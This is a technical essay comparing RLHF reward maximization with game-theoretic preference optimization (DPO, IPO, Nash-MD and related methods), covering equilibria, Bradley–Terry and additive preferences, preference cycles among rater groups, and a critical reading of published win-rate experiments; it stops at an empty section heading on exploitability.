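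The guarantee requires every batch, including the first, to contain at least about C comparisons, and C can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. So even with fresh sampling, the first batch may need to be very large to find good responses that the model rarely writes. As an alternative, Kim and colleagues choose part of the data using an experimental design computed before training, which removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. Under their assumptions, DPO reaches the RLHF solution with or without fresh data, but fresh data changes how fast it gets there.

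A limited policy class is harder to fix. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot raise A relative to C without lowering B. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ to favor A, which lowers B, the best response. At τ = 1, B falls from 33% to about 9%, whereas maximizing the KL-penalized reward over the same policies would raise it to 66%. Neither missing support nor cyclic preferences can explain the failure, because the reference covers all three responses and the comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model.

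If the pairs come from the current policy instead, comparisons with B are common and DPO moves in the right direction. It stops with B at about 63%, short of 66%, because this policy class can't express the true rewards and the logistic loss weights the remaining errors differently than the RLHF objective does.

Refreshing only half of each pair changes the target entirely. Pan and colleagues consider a setting in which the chosen responses stay fixed, for instance because experts wrote them, while the current policy supplies the rejected ones. They conclude that DPO then essentially becomes supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Their closed form applies here, since the two responses in a pair really are independent. Write π_w for the distribution of chosen responses. Setting the rejected distribution equal to π gives the fixed point

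π(y) ∝ π_w(y)^(1/(1+τ)) π_ref(y)^(τ/(1+τ)).

At τ = 0.1, this is a geometric mixture with 91% of the weight on the chosen responses, so it is close to imitating them. The formula does not include any rater's preference between two of the model's own responses.

When preferences form a cycle, fresh data can make matters worse. Suppose a developer takes the DPO policy from the unbalanced example, which answers C 99.3% of the time, samples new pairs from it and fits DPO again with the original uniform reference. B beats C, so the new policy answers B all but about one time in a million. A third batch of ordinary size would consist almost entirely of comparisons of B with itself, which give DPO no training signal. Chen and colleagues find that repeated DPO, like repeated IPO, can oscillate or collapse in this way.

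DPO is more prone to this than IPO. Near the uniform policy, its rewards are four times the differences in win rates, so rounds of complete refitting settle only if τ is above 0.69, four times the threshold for IPO.

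## When the equilibrium is a reward-maximizing policy

Every regularized equilibrium π* is the RLHF solution, the policy that maximizes KL-penalized reward, for the reward r(y) = p(y≻π*), the probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from π*. Wu and colleagues, in their paper on greedy sampling, use this fact to put equilibria and RLHF solutions in a single class, the policies proportional to π_ref(y) exp(f(y)/τ) with f between 0 and 1. Being an RLHF solution for some reward does little by itself to distinguish equilibria from other policies, because any policy π that gives every response some probability is the RLHF solution for the reward τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

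The reward p(y≻π*) also depends on the equilibrium it is supposed to explain. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* notes that the equilibrium logits are the reference logits plus a term linear in the opponent's policy, so changing the opponent changes the reward. An example is the three-response cycle with preferences of 0.8 and a reference policy that answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each.

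| τ | Equilibrium (A, B, C) | Win rates against it (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.2%, 22.4%, 29.3% | 0.48, 0.44, 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 37.3%, 25.8%, 36.9% | 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 |

The implied reward ranks A above B at τ = 0.5 but B above A at τ = 0.1. A reward can replace the game only if it stays the same when τ or the reference policy changes.

### Preferences that add up

Such a reward exists when the opponent has no effect on differences in win rate. This happens if and only if some score u satisfies

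p(y≻y') = 1/2 + u(y) − u(y') for every pair.

One direction follows from averaging over an opponent μ. This gives p(y≻μ) = 1/2 + u(y) − E_μ[u], so the difference between the win rates of y and y' is u(y) − u(y') for every μ.

For the other direction, suppose the difference p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ) is the same for every μ. Against an opponent that always answers y', it equals p(y≻y') − 1/2. Against an opponent that always answers some fixed response z, it equals p(y≻z) − p(y'≻z). The two must agree, so u(y) = p(y≻z) is the required score. (If we allow only opponents with full support, the same conclusion follows by taking limits.)

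With additive preferences, the game falls apart into two separate problems. The first player's payoff becomes

1/2 + J(π₁) − J(π₂),

where J is the RLHF objective with u as the reward. Neither player can influence the other's term, so each simply maximizes J. The equilibrium is therefore the RLHF solution for u, at every τ and for every reference policy. Offline IPO finds the same policy from any data with full support, because it computes a best response and all best responses are now identical. So do IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG at any mixing weight.

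For example, if A, B and C have scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.7 and A beats C with probability 0.8. A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.1 against any opponent. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A about 70.5%, B 26% and C 3.5%.

No other preferences allow a reward that works for every reference policy. To see this, pick any policy π with full support and choose the reference

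π_ref(y) ∝ π(y) exp(−p(y≻π)/τ).

With this reference, π satisfies the equilibrium equation, so every full-support policy is the equilibrium for some reference. A fixed reward that worked for every reference would therefore have to reproduce the win-rate gaps against every full-support policy. For a particular reference, symmetry can still make a fixed reward work. In the 0.8 cycle with a uniform reference, for example, a constant reward gives the equilibrium at every τ.

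Preferences between two responses always satisfy the additivity condition, but with three or more responses the condition is restrictive. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, additivity would require A to beat C with probability 1.1, which is impossible. The scores can span at most 1/2, so additive preferences cannot describe a long sequence of responses in which each is clearly better than the next.

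Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a model that contains both the additive case and Bradley–Terry. Each response has a vector of features, a skew-symmetric matrix turns two such vectors into a number z, and a link function turns z into a probability. With two features per response, z can be

φ₁(y)φ₂(y') − φ₂(y)φ₁(y').

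If the first feature is a score and the second is always 1, z is the difference in scores. The linear link 1/2 + z then gives additive preferences, and the logistic link gives Bradley–Terry. If the features are instead three points spaced evenly around a circle, the same formula gives a cycle. So whether the game reduces to a reward depends on the link as well as on the absence of cycles.

### Bradley–Terry preferences

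Under Bradley–Terry preferences with reward r, the win rate of y is

p(y≻π) = Σ_y' π(y') σ(r(y) − r(y')).

The probability that a response y is preferred to an opponent's response increases with its reward r(y), whoever the opponent is. So if we rank responses by the ratio of their new probability to their probability under the reference policy, the equilibrium and the RLHF solution give the same order.

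The two policies also agree in the limit of weak regularization if a single response, A, has the highest reward. A's win rate against any opponent exceeds that of every other response by at least some fixed amount δ > 0, so its log-odds at equilibrium grow at least as fast as δ/τ. For the case without a penalty, Liu and colleagues state that A is the Condorcet winner and that both RLHF and the game select it.

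At a positive τ they can be far apart. In the two-response example at τ = 0.5, the equilibrium answers A about 65% of the time and the RLHF solution about 94%. The factor of four that separated offline IPO from DPO applies here too, with the equilibrium policy as the opponent. If r(y) > r(y'), then

p(y≻π) − p(y'≻π) < [r(y) − r(y')]/4.

At the same τ, the equilibrium therefore moves the log-odds between two responses less than a quarter as far from their reference value as RLHF does.

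When reward gaps are small, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4. Preferences are then nearly additive with u = r/4, and the equilibrium at τ is close to the RLHF solution at 4τ. The approximation overstates the win-rate gap by about 1% at a preference of 0.6, 16% at 0.8, and 64% at 0.95. In the two-response example, RLHF at τ = 2 gives A a probability of 67%, compared with 65% at the equilibrium.

With three responses, adjusting τ cannot make the match exact. One example is the earlier Bradley–Terry case, in which A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.8.

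| Policy, uniform reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, τ = 0.5 | 93.8% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| RLHF, τ = 2 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.5 | 51.0% | 29.8% | 19.2% |

The two reward gaps are equal, so RLHF gives A over B the same log-odds as B over C at any τ. At the equilibrium, the log-odds are 0.54 for A over B and 0.44 for B over C. The second is smaller because the opponent answers A more often than C, and B and C differ little against A, since both usually lose to it.

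Bradley–Terry preferences are additive only if the rewards take at most two different values. If there are three different values, let a > 0 and b > 0 be the gaps between consecutive ones. Then σ(a + b) − 1/2 is less than the sum of σ(a) − 1/2 and σ(b) − 1/2, so additivity fails.

Munos and colleagues give an example without a KL penalty in which expected reward and win rate favor different policies. Answers A, B and C have rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must choose A exactly twice as often as B. The highest expected reward, about 0.73, comes from choosing A two thirds of the time and B one third. Always choosing C earns only log 2, about 0.69, but wins 50 of every 99 comparisons against the other policy. The two measures differ because expected reward grows with the size of B's advantage, whereas B's probability of winning a comparison cannot exceed 1. Munos and colleagues add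 that a strong KL penalty on the choice between A and B would impose nearly the same restriction, so the difference can also arise in regularized training.

### Using log-odds as the payoff

The mismatch disappears if the players compete for log-odds instead of win rates. Define

ℓ(y, y') = log(p(y≻y')/p(y'≻y))

and let the first player receive the average of ℓ(y, y') minus τ KL(π₁‖π_ref) plus τ KL(π₂‖π_ref). Under Bradley–Terry preferences ℓ(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'), so this payoff is J(π₁) − J(π₂), now with r as the reward. Each player again has a best policy that doesn't depend on the opponent, and the equilibrium is exactly the RLHF solution at the same τ. It is also the policy at which online DPO stops under these preferences.

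The earlier proof also works for any payoff that changes sign when the two responses are swapped. For such a payoff, a fixed reward can replace the game for every reference policy if and only if the payoff is the difference between the two responses' scores. Win rate minus 1/2 meets this condition when preferences are additive, and log-odds meet it when preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

If preferences follow neither model, the choice of payoff changes the equilibrium. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, while C beats A with probability 0.99. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy chooses B 45% of the time in the win-rate game and 62% of the time in the log-odds game. B's share is larger in the log-odds game because B beats C, and C's near-certain win over A counts for much more in log-odds.

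*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) examines games whose payoff is a general function of the preference probability. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a game to select a Condorcet winner when one exists, and to stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group. A broad class of functions meets these conditions, so a designer can change the payoff considerably without losing either property, though the probabilities within a cycle will shift.

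The paper also proves that no smooth function of the preference probability makes the game match preferences exactly. An exact match means that if 80% of raters prefer A to B, the policy produces A four times as often as B. Regularization makes this possible under Bradley–Terry preferences, because the log-odds game with a uniform reference and τ = 1 gives π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). But a language model's reference policy is far from uniform, so in practice the KL penalty pulls the policy towards responses that are already likely under the reference.

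Log-odds are also harder to estimate than preference probabilities. A single verdict, recorded as 0 or 1, is an unbiased estimate of a preference probability, but its log-odds are infinite. Training would have to rely on a preference model's probabilities, and small errors in probabilities near 0 or 1 would become large errors in log-odds. For example, 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.009 in probability and by 2.3 in log-odds.

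### Pooling people with different rewards

Disagreement among raters does not by itself violate the Bradley–Terry model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out one set of assumptions behind it. Each annotator compares two responses deterministically, using a personal, biased estimate of their value. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the pooled choices follow Bradley–Terry. (A uniform distribution of the right width would give additive preferences instead.)

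The model fails when the population contains groups with different rewards. If group k makes up a share w_k of raters and has reward r_k, the pooled preference is

p(y≻y') = Σ_k w_k σ(r_k(y) − r_k(y')).

An average of logistic functions is generally not a logistic function of a difference in rewards, even when the groups of raters being averaged don't disagree about the order. Suppose half the raters follow Bradley–Terry and prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, while the other half are indifferent. The pooled preferences are 0.7 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C. From these, Bradley–Terry predicts 0.84 for A over C, but the actual pooled preference is 0.74, because the indifferent half stays at 0.5 however far apart the responses are.

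When annotators disagree more strongly, pooling their comparisons hides more of what each prefers. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulates two annotators with opposing tastes, who supply 40% and 60% of the comparisons. Over large regions their preferences nearly cancel, so the pooled probability is close to 0.5. A model fitted as if there were only one annotator recovers neither annotator's preferences.

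Like a reward function, a preference function over pooled data can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. If half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pooled preference is 1/2, just as it would be if every rater were indifferent. The equilibrium of the game is the reference policy in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that identification requires rankings of at least three responses. *MiCRo* (2025) instead models the pooled data as a mixture of Bradley–Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt.

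By contrast, if each group has additive preferences 1/2 + u_k(y) − u_k(y'), the pooled preferences have the same form, with the average score in place of u_k. Bradley–Terry preferences are nearly additive when reward gaps are small, so if the gaps are small within every group, the pooled preferences are nearly additive. The equilibrium at τ is then close to the RLHF solution for the groups' average reward at 4τ.

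This also explains why pooling produces strong cycles only when individual raters have strong preferences. Take the three groups from the Condorcet paradox, who rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Let each follow Bradley–Terry with a reward gap of g between neighbors in its ranking. The pooled preference for A over B, and equally for B over C and C over A, is

[2σ(g) + 1 − σ(2g)]/3.

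| Preference between neighbors within a group | Pooled preference around the cycle |
|---|---|
| 67% | 51.1% |
| 80% | 55.3% |
| 99% | 66.0% |

All three responses have the same average reward, so the cycle vanishes to first order in g and comes only from the curvature of the logistic function.

### How often majorities form cycles

To rule out a reward that agrees with every majority, it is enough to check triples, because Liu and colleagues show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses. When each of m ≥ 3 raters independently draws a ranking of n responses, with all rankings equally likely, their lower bound on the probability of a cycle is

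1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂.

The case of three raters shows where the exponential comes from. On any three responses, the raters can submit 6³ = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of these, or one in 18, produce a cycle. If we split the n responses into separate triples, the rankings within different triples are independent, so the chance that no triple is cyclic is at most (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least about 85% with 100 responses and above 99% with 300.

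Assuming that all rankings are equally likely is extreme, because it makes all responses equally good on average. Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight λ(y) and a rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. The exponential bound still holds if the weights stay within fixed limits, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

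In the Luce model, a random rater prefers y to y' with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y')), which is a Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ(y). This reward describes the population's preferences exactly, so they contain no cycles. A small panel can still produce cycles because its majorities may differ from the population's by chance. For a fixed set of responses with different weights λ, cycles become rare as the panel grows.

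So the theorem is strong evidence against a reward if the goal is to satisfy the majorities of one small panel. If the raters are a sample from a larger population, which is how we defined p, cycles in their votes may be sampling noise. Even if all rankings are equally likely, a large panel's majorities are close to 50–50, and a regularized equilibrium would stay near the reference policy. The most important cycles come from real structure, such as the groups above, or from raters who weigh different attributes in different comparisons.

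A cycle somewhere among the responses also need not affect the best one. For the game without a penalty, the relevant event is the absence of a Condorcet winner, and Liu and colleagues give its rate as well. Apart from logarithmic factors, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

which is 1/√n for three raters and 1/n for any even number. It still tends to zero when a minority of the raters have arbitrary rankings. If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium gives probability only to responses in the Smith set, though not necessarily to all of them. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle and the equilibrium uses three.

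### The choice between a reward and a game

Liu and colleagues compare the two approaches without a KL penalty, leaving ties aside.

| Majority preferences | RLHF selects | The game selects |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | The Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner |
| Not Bradley–Terry, with a Condorcet winner | The highest fitted reward, which may be another response | The Condorcet winner |
| No Condorcet winner | Usually one response | A mixture of at least three responses |

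Liu and colleagues' own example leaves room for doubt about the case for the game, even in the middle row, where that case seems clearest. Two of five raters rank the responses A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner, with 60% support against either rival. On uniform data, the fitted reward ranks A first, because everyone prefers A to B. Two raters put C last and none put A last, so someone who wants a broadly acceptable answer might well choose A.

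The regularized game does not always choose C either. With a uniform reference, A's win rate exceeds C's when the opponent answers B more than 20% of the time. Solving the equilibrium equation for the point at which A and C tie gives probabilities of 40% each, with 20% for B, and

τ = 0.3/log 2 ≈ 0.43.

The equilibrium favors A above this value of τ and C below it. The preferences contain no cycle, yet a reward that describes the equilibrium at τ = 0.5 would give the wrong ranking at τ = 0.1.

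When there is no Condorcet winner, Munos and colleagues argue that the game represents diverse preferences better than RLHF does. Their example is a population with three types of rater. One prefers B to A, another A to C and the third C to B, and each type is indifferent otherwise. Unpenalized RLHF always answers A if the first type is slightly less common than the other two, and always answers B if it is slightly more common. The game's equilibrium changes smoothly with the mix of raters and keeps the probability of each response close to a third.

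The KL penalty removes most of this contrast. In one example, the first type makes up 30.3% of raters, the others make up 34.8% each, and the data and the reference are both uniform.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF without a penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| RLHF, τ = 0.1 | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| RLHF, τ = 0.4 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 35% | 33% | 32% |

RLHF with a penalty also changes smoothly with the mix of raters. Much of the remaining difference at τ = 0.1 comes from the same factor of four.

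A stronger argument for the game comes from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which asks how well a method serves the raters' average utility when it sees only their comparisons. Suppose each rater has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows Bradley–Terry with rewards equal to k times those utilities. Apart from sampling error, the regularized equilibrium achieves at least a fraction

(2/k) (1 − e^(−k))/(1 + e^(−k))

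of the best average utility available to any policy that is no further from the reference. (The paper writes β for k.) The guarantee is 92% at k = 1 and 39% at k = 5. The fraction equals 4(σ(k) − 1/2)/k, which compares the average slope of the logistic function between 0 and k with its slope at zero. It approaches 1 when preferences are mild and therefore nearly additive, and it weakens as the logistic function bends. The guarantee needs no common reward, so it covers populations whose pooled preferences form cycles.

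Munos and colleagues also make a practical argument for preference models. The fitted reward changes with the data, so each new round of responses may require a new reward model. A preference model takes both responses as input and, with enough data, learns the same function whichever policy generated them, so developers can keep it and extend it from one round to the next. This advantage shrinks when data is limited, because the model will still be least accurate on the kinds of pairs that were rare in its training data.

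On the other hand, a reward model scores each response once, while a preference model must evaluate pairs. Preferences computed by applying σ to reward differences also satisfy p(y≻y') + p(y'≻y) = 1 by construction. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* points out that several current preference models don't guarantee this kind of symmetry, which its Smith-set result requires. Training on a fixed reward also avoids the rotation that a preference cycle causes in self-play, because the target doesn't change.

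The randomness of an equilibrium mixture can also be a drawback. Pásztor and colleagues object to it where users need consistent answers. Giving a different medical recommendation each time for the same case is a poor way to represent disagreement among doctors. For requests such as a poem or a gift idea, though, a divided population may want that variety.

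## What experiments on language models show

In language-model experiments, methods with the same fixed point and the same τ rarely win equally often against each other, and one has beaten another by as much as 71% to 29%. If both had reached the same regularized equilibrium, they would have the same policy, and a judge comparing their responses would prefer each half the time.

Three studies compare the methods directly. Calandriello and colleagues trained summarizers in 2024, using a model tiny by current standards. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on prompts about safety. Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions.

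| | T5X, 770M | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | News articles to summarize | PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHFlow collection |
| Preferences in training | 3B model | 2B model | 2B model |
| Final judge | PaLM 2 | Same 2B model | Gemma 3, 27B |
| Test | 2,000 prompts for each of 9 pairings of runs | 100 prompts, 10 responses each | Held-out prompts, each pair judged in both orders |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation over the 9 pairings | None given | 99.9% intervals |

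### The win rates

In the summarization study, online IPO won 62.1% of comparisons against Nash-MD-PG (standard deviation 3.0 points) and 60.8% against online DPO (3.8 points). It won 79.1% against a baseline trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model. It won 51.5% against IPO-MD (2.4 points), so the two were indistinguishable. Nash-MD-PG and online DPO were also close, at 48% to 52%.

Zhou and colleagues trained with each method for ten epochs and compared every epoch's checkpoint with the reference policy. The table lists each method's best checkpoint and how often the best EGPO checkpoint beat it. Online IPO 2 is the method of Calandriello and colleagues, and Online IPO 1 is the version that approximates uniform sampling of the pairs.

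| Method | Win rate over the reference | EGPO's win rate over the method |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 54.2% |
| Online IPO 1 | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| Online IPO 2 | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.6% |

In the study by Tiapkin and colleagues, online DPO, online IPO and Nash Prox each beat the starting model 93% to 94% of the time. The margins were much smaller when the three were compared with each other. Online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% to 47.2%, the reverse of the 2024 ranking. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time and online IPO 56.3%. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available implementations would have needed about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

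These percentages count only the pairs on which the judge preferred the same response in both orders. Tiapkin and colleagues dropped the other judgments, about 40% of the total. If we count those as ties and assume the share was 40% for every pair of methods, online DPO's score against online IPO falls to 51.7% and Nash Prox's to 53.8%.

### Runs with different values of τ

The strength of regularization is part of the definition of the game, so two runs with different values of τ have different equilibria. Calandriello and colleagues tuned τ for each method by its win rate over the reinforcement-learning baseline. They ended up with 1.0 for online IPO and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG. (The sweep they describe runs from 0.1 to 10, so the second value presumably came from a separate search.)

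At τ = 1.0, the equilibrium can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of 2.7 relative to the reference. At τ = 0.008, the limit is exp(125), which is effectively no limit. The 62% win rate therefore compares two tuned training recipes and isn't evidence of which method comes closer to the equilibrium of a given game.

At τ = 5.0, the DPO runs had a target much closer to that of online IPO. When preferences are mild, online DPO stops near the equilibrium for a quarter of its own τ, which here is 1.25. The same factor of four may explain why, elsewhere in the paper, IPO and DPO scored alike at small τ but IPO's score fell much faster as τ grew. We would expect this if IPO at τ resembles DPO at 4τ.

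IPO-MD also used τ = 1.0, with a mixing weight of 0.125. At this τ, the mixture is so close to the policy that changing the opponent shifts the log-odds between two responses by at most 0.125. The near-tie between IPO-MD and online IPO matches the theory's prediction for two runs close to their targets.

If a policy changes the reference's odds between any two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), it can win at most σ(1/(2τ)) of its comparisons with the reference, which is 62% at τ = 1.0. This bound holds for any judge that treats the two responses symmetrically. The policy can reach it when responses fall into a good group and a bad group, and every good response beats every bad one. At τ = 1.0, this happens when the reference writes good responses 38% of the time and the policy writes them 62% of the time.

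Yet online IPO beat the reinforcement-learning baseline 79% of the time, and Calandriello and colleagues had chosen that baseline for its performance against the reference. Strongly cyclic preferences could explain this result, but it seems more likely that the evaluated policy was further from the reference than the exact equilibrium at τ = 1.0 would be. Generating the test summaries at a low temperature could have moved it further, since a low temperature makes likely responses even more likely. Dividing log-probabilities by response length during training would also weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference.

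The later study by Tiapkin and colleagues has a milder version of the same problem. Their search selected τ = 0.01 for online DPO and online IPO, and 0.001 for Nash Prox. Given the factor of four, online DPO's setting corresponds roughly to the equilibrium for 0.0025 or less. Online IPO, which came last of the three, therefore had the strongest effective regularization. Its grid also included 0.001, but it did worse against the starting model at that value. The study is reasonable as a comparison of tuned methods, though Nash Prox had an extra setting to tune, which allowed up to 27 combinations, against 9 for each of the others.

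### Different scores at the same τ

Zhou and colleagues used τ = 0.1 for all training, so their results come closer to a controlled test. EGPO and both versions of online IPO have the same regularized equilibrium, yet EGPO beat Online IPO 2 about 65% of the time and Online IPO 1 about 57%. Nash-MD and Nash-MD-PG both used a mixing weight of 0.125, so they share a fixed point, which differs slightly from that equilibrium. Nash-MD beat Nash-MD-PG in 70% to 71% of comparisons.

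One likely cause is that Nash-MD-PG, which is not contrastive, has a noisier gradient. Part of the 70% may also come from differences in implementation. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own trainer for Nash-MD but took Nash-MD-PG from the TRL library, where they fixed a bug that made it sample from the wrong policy when training small adapters instead of the full model.

Training also ended too early to show whether it had converged. EGPO beat the reference 62.5% of the time after one epoch, and Online IPO 1 needed two epochs to pass that rate. Most of the curves were nearly flat by the tenth epoch, but the learning rate was shrinking on a schedule, which flattens curves whether or not training has converged. MPO's win rate stayed between 57% and 59% for six epochs, jumped to 71.9% in the seventh, and fell to 66.3% by the tenth. The jump may have come when MPO replaced its frozen reference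 model. If training had stopped after six epochs, MPO would have ranked fifth of six.

The methods also differed in how they sampled training pairs. EGPO, Nash-MD and Online IPO 1 sampled them from the current model at temperature 2, restricted to the ten most probable next tokens. Online IPO 2 and Nash-MD-PG sampled at temperature 1 without that restriction. If a network can't represent the equilibrium exactly, the choice of pairs affects which policy training ends with. Zhou and colleagues tested every model at temperature 1 but cut off the least probable tokens, so the tested policies differed slightly from the trained ones.

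Nan and colleagues also matched τ in a 2026 experiment. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO and with DENPO, the practical version of their exploratory method, using the same step size and τ for both in each comparison. They repeated every configuration three times. The scores are win rates on two chat benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o mini. Each entry is a mean with its standard deviation.

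| Setting | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| Default η, τ = 0.0025 | INPO | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
| Default η, τ = 0.0025 | DENPO | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| 8 × default η, τ = 0.000625 | INPO | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 17.7 ± 5.4 |
| 8 × default η, τ = 0.000625 | DENPO | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

DENPO and INPO perform about equally well at the default setting. Exploration may not fully explain DENPO's advantage with the larger step and weaker penalty. In the INPO loss, the target for the gap between winner and loser is η/2, which is about 67 at the default setting and 533 at the larger step. One epoch of training per round, with a learning rate of one in a million, is unlikely to bring the gap near 533. The updates that Nan and colleagues tested may therefore have been far from the exact mirror-descent steps in the theory.

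The two methods also used different data. INPO generated eight responses to each prompt and kept the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest differences in reward. DENPO trained on one pair for every prompt. INPO assumes that its pairs are independent draws from the current policy. Filtering by reward margin breaks this assumption, so even at equal τ, INPO's fixed point may no longer be the regularized equilibrium.

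### Noise from training runs and from selection

In the summarization study, the win rates between online IPO, IPO-MD, DPO, SLiC (a variant of DPO with a hinge loss) and Nash-MD-PG had standard deviations of 2.0 to 4.1 points, depending on the pairing. If the verdicts were independent, 2,000 comparisons would give a standard error of only about 1.1 points, so most of this spread must come from the random seeds used in training.

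Tiapkin and colleagues give intervals of ±1.7 points for the contests among their trained models, but these cover only the noise in judging. If their training runs varied as much as those in 2024, online DPO's 2.8-point lead over online IPO could easily disappear in a second run. The judging noise may also be larger than ±1.7 points. By their formula, that interval corresponds to about 13,000 consistent judgments, but their validation set had only about 4,220 prompts. If the test used several responses to each prompt, the judgments were not independent, although the formula assumes they were.

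The differences that Zhou and colleagues report are harder to judge because the paper gives no error bars. If the 1,000 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points. But ten responses share each prompt, and if the outcome depended entirely on the prompt, the standard error could be as large as 5 points. EGPO's lead over Online IPO 2 is large enough to be convincing even with that error, but its lead of 2 or 3 points over MPO may not be.

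All three studies also used win rates against a fixed opponent to choose what to compare. Calandriello and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning baseline as the opponent, then retrained each method with three seeds and tested it on different prompts, which removes much of the luck from the selection. Zhou and colleagues picked the two checkpoints of each method that did best against the reference. Tiapkin and colleagues chose settings by win rate against the starting model, using the same 27B judge as in the final comparison.

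Even apart from luck, choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate against a fixed opponent is a problem. It selects the checkpoint closest to a best reply to that opponent, with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. An equilibrium policy can therefore have a lower win rate against that opponent than a policy that has moved further from the reference, as it does in the two-response example when compared with always answering A.

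### What a pairwise win rate can show

If two methods share an equilibrium and a τ, and the judge is the preference function they trained on, a win rate clearly different from 50% proves that at least one of them has not reached the equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues compared EGPO and Online IPO 2 under these conditions and found such a win rate, so the two methods cannot both have been at the equilibrium.

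It is less clear which checkpoint was further from the equilibrium, because a win rate leaves out the KL penalties. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy can win only 34% of comparisons against a rival if the rival's KL divergence from the reference is at least 1.6 larger. Such a difference would not be surprising for long texts. To interpret the result, we would need each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference as well as its win rate.

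The other two studies judged the final policies with a different model from the one that supplied preferences in training. This helps avoid rewarding a policy for exploiting errors in the training model, but a policy that wins under PaLM 2 may not win in the game it was trained to play. The summarization study also trained its preference model on comparisons of Reddit post summaries, but trained its policies on news articles.

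In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, MPO's two selected checkpoints beat the reference 71.9% and 70.2% of the time, slightly less than the 72.8% and 72.9% for Nash-MD. Yet MPO won all four direct comparisons with Nash-MD, with win rates of 50.8% to 53.6%. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as non-transitive behavior of the preference model, but the results do not form a cycle, because MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference. The differences are also small enough to be noise.

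Even with exact win rates, a single reward function could produce such a reversal. Suppose the reference always earns a reward of 0, policy X always earns 1, and policy Y earns 5 on 60% of its responses and −1 on the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, X beats the reference 73% of the time and Y beats it only 70% of the time, but Y beats X 64% of the time. Y's largest rewards add little to its win rate against the reference, which it would usually beat anyway, but they add more against X. If the reversal is real, it does rule out additive preferences, because under them the policy with the higher win rate over the reference would also win the direct comparison.

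Calandriello and colleagues conclude from their win rates that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods, but beating the others in a tournament can't establish this. For example, a tournament on the three-response cycle with preferences of 0.8 could have three policies, one that always answers A, one that always answers B, and the uniform policy. The first beats the second 80% of the time and ties with the third, so it finishes first with an average of 65%. The uniform policy is the equilibrium, yet it finishes second with 50%. Always answering A comes first only because the tournament has no policy that always answers C, which would beat it 80% of the time.

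Testing a policy against a rival gives a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is. An upper bound requires the strongest possible opponent, and the models in these tournaments were trained for other purposes.

### Measuring exploitability

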